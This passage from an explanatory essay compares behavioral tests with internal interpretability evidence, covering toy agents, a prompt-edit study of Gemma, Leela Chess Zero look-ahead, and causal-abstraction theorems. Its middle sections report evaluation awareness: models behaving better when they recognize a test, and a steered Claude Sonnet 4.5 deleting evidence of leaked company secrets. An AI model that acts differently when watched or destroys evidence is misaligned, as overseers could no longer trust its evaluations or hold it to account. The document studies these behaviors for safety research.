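Even a change to the game state can create a situation that the agent never meets in play. Amidar is deterministic, and Atrey and colleagues suggest that the agent may have memorized which action goes with which score, in which case the score guides ordinary play. But ordinary play never produces a false score next to an unchanged board, so the change may instead have disrupted a network that normally ignores the score. That would be the environmental equivalent of activating a dormant pathway. Breakout raises a similar doubt, because an agent that nearly always opens its tunnel in the same place may recognize tunnels there but not a mirrored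 one.

Finally, the tests may include too few situations. If an agent misbehaves in one situation in 1,000, a random sample of 100 will miss it about 90 percent of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰ = 0.905). If the agent passes all 100 tests, we can be 95 percent confident only that it misbehaves in less than about 3 percent of situations like those in the sample.

### What identical behavior leaves open

Behavior alone cannot settle some questions about an agent. For example, one network might compute x = unit 1 + unit 2, where both units encode the coin's side, while another computes x = 2 × unit 1 and ignores unit 2. The two agents have the same action probabilities in every possible grid, so changing the environment cannot tell them apart, but ablating unit 2 can. The difference matters to someone who plans to edit the networks, though not to someone who only wants to predict the agents' moves. Similarly,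 in the hidden-automaton tasks, agents that failed in nearly the same way differed widely in whether a probe could read the state.

More often, two agents behave alike in every situation tested and differ in others. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much an observer can infer about the untested situations. They assume the agent acts as if it had a causal model of the world and chooses whatever that model predicts will work best. They also assume the model is right about the effects of each decision in the training environment. The observer sees the decisions and their results, but not the model.

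In Bellot and colleagues' main example, an agent chooses between two treatments. Patients belong to five equally common groups that the observer can't tell apart. Blood pressure is either 0 or 1, and is 1 only in groups 1 and 4. Then all patients take a second drug that sets their blood pressure to 1. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that fit every earlier observation but lead to different treatment choices.

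| Success rate | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the second drug, both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

The models agree about groups 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already 1. In those groups B works for everyone and A for half, which gives B a lead of 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 as a share of all patients. Nobody has observed the other 60 percent of patients at a blood pressure of 1, so they could raise or lower B's lead by up to 0.6. The agent's own estimate of B's advantage can therefore lie anywhere from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, and the observer can't tell which treatment it will choose. If the unseen share were only 10 percent and B's lead were still 0.2, the advantage would be at least 0.1, and the observer could be sure that the agent would choose B.

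Observing the agent in more environments narrows the range. If the agent learns that something about the patients has changed, but the change is unspecified, the observer can't exclude any decision. The range also widens if the agent pursues a proxy, a goal that only correlates with the success the observer measures. Suppose at least 90 percent of treatments that succeed by the observer's measure also succeed by the agent's. The lower limit of B's advantage then falls from −0.4 to −0.64. With no assumption about the correlation, the observer can't infer anything about the agent's choices in the new environment from its behavior in the old one.

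These are worst-case results because they cover every model that fits the observations, however unlikely training is to produce it. They also apply to an observer who has to predict what the agent will do without testing it. A researcher who can give the agent patients on the second drug will see which treatment it chooses, so the limits are most serious for situations that nobody can set up in advance.

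### Prompt edits as the standard for explanations

For language models, the environment is often just text, so researchers can change it easily and repeatedly. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship program, used such changes to judge other ways of explaining behavior. Its automated pipeline collects 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, most from real conversations. An investigator model picks out unexpected behavior, then edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways and measures how often the behavior occurs after each edit.

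In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a program that contained the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses it misstated the function's range, for example by giving the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9 when it is 2 to 11. After the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had caused the error.

The researchers turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behavior occurs. They labeled a claim true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if the change was at most 15 points, and they left out the rest. The wide margin is useful because a rate estimated from 30 responses is rough. The difference between two such rates near 50 percent has a standard error of about 13 points.

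A predictor model then read the original exchange and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also send up to five queries to a tool that reads Gemma's activations. The tools were an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations, a natural-language autoencoder, which describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder, which lists the active features. The table gives the AUROC for 1,294 claims about Gemma.

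| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two clearly made Gemini's predictions worse. More queries and longer readouts made no difference for Opus. The main reason seems to be that the readouts mention the prompt feature and the behavior but not whether one causes the other. The natural-language autoencoder produced an explicit causal statement for only 3 of 479 true claims.

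A readout can also suggest the wrong cause. In a task with tools for the streaming site Twitch, Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default value in the description of an unrelated tool, and the behavior disappeared when the investigator changed that default. But the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions referred to famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor therefore gave less weight to the prompt as the source of the name, and lowered its probability for the correct claim from 0.56 to 0.32.

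The result extends earlier findings about probes, but it doesn't show that internal methods in general don't help. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and activation patching, because editing the activations would come close to running the experiment that the predictor has to predict. The study therefore leaves open how well those interventions would do. The standard also favors behavioral methods. Every label comes from a prompt edit, so the test covers only behavior whose cause somebody can find and edit in the prompt. Nobody knows the best possible score, since some effects may be unpredictable without running the edit. The same kinds of internal tools have helped in auditing games, where researchers train a hidden quirk into a model and the quirk shows up as a concept that the prompt doesn't contain.

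The behavioral standard itself needed filtering. Of 1,637 candidate claims about Gemma, 204 did not hold up when another agent made the described edit from scratch. Of the remaining 1,433, 139 came from "fat-hand" edits, which changed more than one thing. About a fifth of the candidates failed one of these two checks.

Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on such readouts as only suggestive, and testing them by editing the prompt or the activations where possible. In a comment on the forum version of the study, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of the researchers adds that internal tools should be most useful where a good behavioral test is hard to build. The main example is a model that refrains from serious harm because it has recognized a test but doesn't say so. A behavioral test would make the scenario more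 realistic to see whether the model then causes harm, but it is very hard to stage a realistic opportunity to kill someone.

### When the agent recognizes the test

Suppose every grid in the laboratory has a gray border, grids elsewhere have none, and the coin agent behaves differently when it sees the border. However many grids the researcher tries, the measurements of B(X) then describe only how the agent behaves on grids with borders. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines evaluation awareness as behavior that varies with information correlated with being tested, which includes this case. The dependence may be an accidental failure to generalize, or it may be strategic, with the agent pursuing different objectives in different contexts. The paper argues that when the dependence is strategic, a finite number of tests can't identify which policy the agent has.

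Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to its awareness of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was in a test.

One way to change the environment is to tell the model whether it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tried this on a model built to reveal unspoken awareness through a marker in its output. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker almost to zero, while steering the activations had a weaker effect. Telling it that it was in deployment also did much less, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. This method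 is less reliable with an ordinary model, since a prompt that denies being a test may itself look like a test.

### Suppressing the representation of a test

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes experiments that edited the model's activations instead. The researchers found 14 directions in the activations that seemed to represent being in a test or an unreal situation. Ten were sparse-autoencoder features, such as one for fake or suspicious content. The other four were differences between activations on paired sentences, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The researchers steered the model away from one direction at a time while it worked through scenarios where it could misbehave.

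| Test | Responses that mention a test | Misaligned actions, no edit | Misaligned actions, awareness suppressed | Misaligned actions, older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

On the first test, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention testing less often, but for most directions the rate of misaligned actions rose to at most 5 percent. In one scenario, the model works for a company and has shared the company's secrets with students. It learns that it could delete the evidence without leaving a record. Normally it refuses to do so, and its answer doesn't mention a test. When the researchers suppressed the direction that separates testing from ordinary conversation,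 it deleted the evidence. Someone reading the original answer could not have known that anything related to testing had affected the refusal.

The researchers also steered along ten random features at the same strength as the chosen ones. This reduced talk of testing less than steering along the chosen features did, and it produced no misaligned actions, so the chosen features' effect is probably not due to a general disturbance. The control is weaker for the four paired-sentence directions, including the one that led to the deleted files, because their strengths varied and were not matched to the random features. Anthropic also notes that the edited model, unusually, deleted the files without reasoning aloud about it, and that the edit may have impaired its reasoning. Some directions may mix awareness of testing with a tendency to behave well, though their apparent meanings make this less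 likely.

Whether these directions affect the model's behavior when nobody edits them is a separate question. The feature for fake or suspicious content offers some evidence that they do. During training, it became more active on such tests while misaligned actions became rarer, and suppressing it made those actions more common again. But the 8–9 percent figure is not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in real use, because the scenarios are designed to elicit misbehavior and the researchers adjusted the strength of the edits to get large effects.

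The effects were also limited in later models. According to the online summary *Evaluation Awareness*, suppressing such directions in Claude Mythos Preview made the model more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

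Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes natural-language autoencoder readouts from an early version of the model. In a simulated conversation with an emotionally dependent user, the readouts described a synthetic exchange under evaluation, although nobody had mentioned grading, and the model behaved well. In other cases, the readouts indicated that the model represented the environment as fake, and it still carried out an unauthorized action. A representation of being tested can therefore accompany either kind of behavior. These analyses only read the activations, so they don't show whether the model would have acted differently without that representation. They also used the same kind of tool that failed to help predictors in the prompt-editing study.

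## Does either kind of evidence have priority?

Changing an agent's environment and editing its network can support different conclusions even after a researcher has checked both experiments for mistakes. The researcher can then favor the behavioral evidence, favor the internal evidence, or choose between them based on the claim in dispute. All three policies face a hard case when two agents behave identically in every situation anyone has tried but work differently inside.

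Suppose two coin agents move on a grid five squares wide. Each agent's input is its own column number and the coin's, which always differ. One agent compares the numbers and sets x to 2 if the coin's is larger and to −2 if it is smaller. The other has memorized the answers using 20 units, one for each possible pair of columns, and whichever unit is active sets x to 2 or −2. In all 20 situations, both agents step toward the coin with probability 0.88. If a researcher adds a sixth column and puts the coin there, the comparing agent still steps right with probability 0.88. But no unit in the memorizing agent responds to the new pair, so x is 0 and the agent steps right half the time.

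### Behavior first

The argument for giving behavior priority starts from the premise that explaining an agent means explaining what it does. On this view, claims about the agent's internals matter only for the behavior they predict, and a claim that predicts none is empty. If such a claim conflicts with what researchers observe the agent doing, they must revise or reject the claim.

This reasoning works well for networks that behave alike on every possible input. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine an ordinary English language model and a copy with one extra neuron. The neuron is −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine, but it has no outgoing weights, so, like the coin agent's color unit, it can be read but has no effect on the output. Anyone explaining what the two models write can ignore it.

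The two coin agents are harder for this view. The claim that one of them has memorized its answers has content because it predicts trouble in column 6, but nothing in the 20 observations supports that prediction. A defender can reply that the researcher should build the wider grid and watch, because the new behavior would show whether the prediction is right, and the internal evidence would only have suggested where to look.

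That reply works when somebody can run the test, but not for situations that nobody can stage, such as a realistic opportunity for serious harm. Researchers may also want to know how an agent will respond to further training. The memorizing agent would have to learn ten new pairs to cope with column 6, while the comparing agent would have nothing to learn. So even if behavior is all that needs explaining, the behavior observed so far is only part of it, and the premise is no reason to give that part priority over a well-supported internal account.

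### Internals first

The opposite view starts from the fact that many mechanisms fit any finite set of observations. The agent's behavior in a new situation depends on which one it has. Defenders of this view conclude that researchers have to examine the agent's internal mechanisms, and that a prediction based on the mechanism should outweigh one that extrapolates from past behavior.

This is clearly right for the coin agents. Anyone who inspects their weights will find either one comparison or 20 separate units, and can work out what happens in column 6. A large network's weights also determine its output for every input, but using all of them to find the output for a new input amounts to running the agent on it, which is a behavioral test. An internal account is useful for prediction mainly when it is simpler than the network, and several simpler accounts may fit equally well.

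Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether internal evidence removes the ambiguity that was supposed to be the weakness of behavioral evidence. They used networks that had learned Boolean functions and were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. The ambiguity remained. Several circuits reproduced the same behavior, and a single circuit had several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed the causal tests on the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it.

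### Matching any network to any algorithm

A theorem makes this objection much stronger. To test whether a network follows an algorithm, researchers look for a part of the network that corresponds to one of the algorithm's variables. Replacing that part's activations on one input with its activations on another should change the network's output exactly as swapping the variable's values would change the algorithm's output. Because networks often spread a variable over many units, researchers first redescribe a layer's activations in new coordinates, using an invertible function called an alignment map. Distributed alignment search (DAS), for example, normally uses a rotation.

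Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any invertible function, some map will make any network match any algorithm perfectly. They assume that

- the possible inputs are countable;
- every layer keeps different inputs distinct;
- every layer has some state that leads to each possible output;
- the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's steps in the right order;
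- the network already solves the task.

A layer that keeps all inputs distinct contains enough information to identify each one, so a sufficiently complicated map can assign every swapped combination to a state that happens to produce the output the algorithm requires. The match then comes from the map and provides almost no evidence about the network. Such a map could make the memorizing agent look as if it compared columns.

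The researchers also trained such maps on the earlier name-copying task. In Pythia models with random initial weights, the swaps produced the right name 100 percent of the time. The maps also worked on two small trained models that had never learned the task. The theorem doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes a network that solves the task.

One reply is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model tested (410 million parameters), linear maps became more successful during training, roughly as the model's skill improved. A flexible eight-layer map succeeded almost perfectly both before and throughout training. This favors linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues admit they cannot formally justify this impression. A linear map would also miss a variable that the network stores nonlinearly.

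*Parasite Features* shows that linear maps can mislead too. For example, in the two-unit coin agent from earlier, unit 1 holds the coin's side, unit 2 holds its color, and x is 2 × unit 1, so the agent ignores color. A researcher can describe the same activations with two other numbers, c = unit 2 and d = unit 1 − unit 2. No information is lost, since unit 1 is c + d. But x is now 2 × (c + d), so c, which records the color, seems to affect x. The table shows what happens when the researcher changes c to its value for the other color and holds d fixed.

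| Coin | Units 1 and 2 before | d | Units 1 and 2 after | x after | Likely step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver, left | −1, −1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 2 | Right |
| Silver, right | 1, −1 | 2 | 3, 1 | 6 | Right |
| Gold, right | 1, 1 | 0 | −1, −1 | −2 | Left |
| Gold, left | −1, 1 | −2 | −3, −1 | −6 | Left |

Swapping in "gold" always sends the agent right, and swapping in "silver" always sends it left. The edit has linked a direction that tracks the color to a direction that moves the agent. In two of the four rows, the edit produces a state that natural coins also produce, so a check for unnatural activations would miss the problem in those rows, but recoloring the coin would reveal it.

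Changing the input helps less when the variable matters to the task, as with the order of the names in GPT-2. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers correctly 99.1 percent of the time, and the right answer depends on whether the units digits produce a carry. The researchers found a linear map that appeared to locate the carry at one layer, but one direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and a perpendicular direction raised or lowered the answer by 10. They could also link the carry signal to changes of amounts other than 10, which no method of addition requires. Removing both directions lowered accuracy only to 98.8 percent, whereas a model that always left out the carry would be right about 55 percent of the time, since 45 percent of sums with random digits involve one.

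A better reply to the theorem is to test the map on new inputs. The flexible maps that Sutter and colleagues trained mostly failed when the test sentences contained different names from the training sentences. They describe the perfect map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, and the proof does not show that anyone could learn it from limited data.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) develop this into a philosophical answer in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They compare the theorem to arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose definition, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. They accept the theorem's conclusion that, with unrestricted maps, the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but they deny that every such implementation explains anything. In their view, a good explanation should also predict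 how the system will handle untried inputs and respond to further training. They cite experiments in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle variants of a task, such as a price comparison in an unfamiliar currency.

By this standard, a map that makes the memorizing agent look like a comparing one fails in column 6. The reply defends internal accounts by using new behavior to judge them, which concedes a good deal to the behavior-first view. It also leaves the internals-first view weakest where people most want to use it, in situations where nobody can test the agent. Researchers can't check directly that an internal account still holds there, so they can only test it in other new situations and judge whether those are similar enough.

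### Priority that depends on the claim

The remaining position is that neither kind of evidence has priority in general. "This agent walks to the coin on five-column grids", "this agent compares columns" and "this agent would walk to a coin in column 6" are different claims. A test bears directly on a claim if it changes or observes what the claim is about. Otherwise, drawing a conclusion about the claim from the test requires a further assumption. The 20 behavioral tests settle the claim about five-column grids. They do not settle whether the agent compares columns, and they support the claim about column 6 only if the agent does not rely on memorized pairs.

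Grant and colleagues stress that an unnatural edit can distort the evidence for one claim about the inside of a network without affecting the evidence for another. Suppose a unit receives h1 − h2 from the previous layer, and an edit adds 3 to both h1 and h2. The unit's input stays the same, so evidence about that input is unaffected, but the edit would badly distort evidence about what h1 alone contributes.

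One objection to this position is that it lets everybody be right. Suppose a researcher claims that the agent responds to the coin's color, but recoloring the coin has no effect. The researcher can switch to the claim that steering along a color direction makes the agent turn around, but doing so gives up the original claim. Researchers can make such a switch visible by stating in advance which claim they are testing and which result would refute it.

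A more serious difficulty is that some claims are about both behavior and internals. "This agent plans ahead" implies that the agent will cope with certain new problems and that something inside it represents future moves. The claim-relative view gives neither kind of evidence priority for such claims. It is still the most defensible of the three views, because it requires predictions, as the behavior-first view does, without treating past behavior as the only evidence that counts. But it needs a way to weigh conflicting results that bear on the same claim.

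### How much a null result should count

A result favors the hypothesis under which it was more likely to occur. In the language of probability,

odds after the result = odds before × P(result if the part is unused) / P(result if the part is used).

Suppose a researcher ablates a part and the agent's behavior doesn't change. A part that the agent uses and cannot replace would rarely give this result, so the likely explanations are that the agent doesn't use the part or that a spare copy or self-repair makes up for the loss. To illustrate with invented probabilities, say that an unused part gives a null result 95 percent of the time, a part with a backup gives one 50 percent of the time, and the two hypotheses were equally likely beforehand. The odds that the part is unused become 0.95/0.50 = 1.9 to 1, or about 66 percent, so the null result is only weak evidence that the agent doesn't use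 the part.

The researcher can then remove the part together with its suspected backups and count the result as null if this does no more harm than removing the backups alone. If a used part now gives a null result only 10 percent of the time, the odds that a part with a null result is unused are 0.95/0.10 = 9.5 to 1, a probability of about 90 percent.

| Result | Probability if unused | Probability if used but backed up | Chance it is unused, starting from 50% | Chance it is unused, starting from 20% |
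|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablation: null | 95% | 50% | 66% | 32% |
| Joint ablation: null | 95% | 10% | 90% | 70% |
| Joint ablation: extra harm | 5% | 90% | 5% | 1% |

The last column is for a researcher who already had good reason to think the agent uses the part, perhaps because activating it turns the agent around. After a null result from a single ablation, this researcher should still think the agent probably uses the part.

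Repeating the same ablation is usually less informative than running a different test. A backup that hides the loss on one grid will probably hide it on others, so ten null results on ten grids may provide little more evidence than one. If the results were independent, they would raise the odds to 1.9¹⁰, or about 600 to 1.

A researcher can estimate these probabilities by ablating parts that are known to matter, in networks with and without backups, and counting how often the ablation has no effect. Without such a count, even the Llama result is hard to weigh. Removing the supposed carry directions lowered accuracy slightly more than removing random pairs of directions, which left it at 99.12 percent on average. *Parasite Features* (Sutter et al.) calls the small drop strong evidence but not proof that the model doesn't use the carry directions, because other parts might have compensated.

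### Look-ahead in a chess network

Agreement between methods is the strongest evidence when the methods go wrong for different reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three results is four times as likely if a hypothesis is true as if it is false. Together they raise the hypothesis's odds 64-fold if their errors are independent, but perhaps only fourfold if one mistake could produce all three.

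Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that, like AlphaZero, combines a neural network with a search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether the network looks ahead without the search. The network has 109 million parameters and keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a much weaker one did not. They counted each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the one the player makes after the opponent's reply.

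For the patching test, the researchers changed one detail of the board, which strongly affected Leela's choice of move but barely affected the weaker network's. They then copied activations from the changed board into the original run, one square at a time. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The largest effect from any other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the first move's landing square, averaged 0.55.

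They also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting that one connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 connections together had much less effect. A probe identified the third move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent on a copy of the network with random weights.

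Each method helps make up for the limitations of the others. The probe might have read information that the network never uses, but patching shows that the activations on that square matter. Patching alone can't show what those activations represent, and it might have activated a dormant pathway. The probe and the ablated connection reduce both concerns. Together, the results are strong evidence that the network represents the third move and uses that information to choose the first.

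The three tests are weaker evidence for step-by-step look-ahead because they share some limitations. They use the same puzzles, and a network that recognized a familiar tactical pattern, including its usual follow-up, could pass all three. The puzzle selection also favored sacrifices. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move in 83 percent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 percent of the original collection, and the effects were weaker in the other selected puzzles.

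Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to longer sequences. Patching the square of the fifth move had a clear effect in many types of puzzle, and there were faint signs of an effect for the seventh. The attention head mattered most when the opponent immediately captured the piece that had just moved. In three-move puzzles where all the moves landed on different squares, no single head mattered much. Cruz also studied positions where the network had no clear preference between two first moves. Disturbing the square of the third move in one line often made the network favor the other line, as expected if it evaluated both.

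The evidence about the opponent's moves remains in conflict. Probes decoded these moves accurately, but patching their squares had little effect. The network might hold this information without using it. But Jenner and colleagues had already suggested that the effect is weak because removing information about the opponent's best reply doesn't lower the network's rating of the player's first move. If so, patching would probably have little effect even if the network used the information, so the result is only weak evidence that it doesn't. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

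In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) replaced the same engine's attention and MLP layers with sparse approximations and traced the pathways through them. They report tactical considerations that people can recognize and check, and signs that the network processes several in parallel. This method doesn't start from the squares of a known solution, so it adds more than another patching experiment would.

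Even a well-supported mechanism may not determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read a preferred move from each layer by switching off the contributions of all later layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which some intermediate layer preferred the correct move but the full network chose another. The earlier signs of look-ahead were still present in these puzzles. The probe identified the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in solved puzzles, and cutting the same attention connection still made the correct move less likely. Someone who knew only about the look-ahead would have wrongly expected the network to choose the correct move, while its actual choice would have suggested that it had missed the tactic.

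The researchers think that a learned preference for safe play overrides the solution in the last layers. When they steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of these puzzles. But most of the solutions involve a sacrifice, so any push toward riskier play should help. In a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering solved 62.4 percent of those whose solution the network had found and then dropped, but also 34.4 percent of those that no layer had solved. The difference between the two rates supports their explanation better than the 71.7 percent does, since a general push toward risk would help with both groups.
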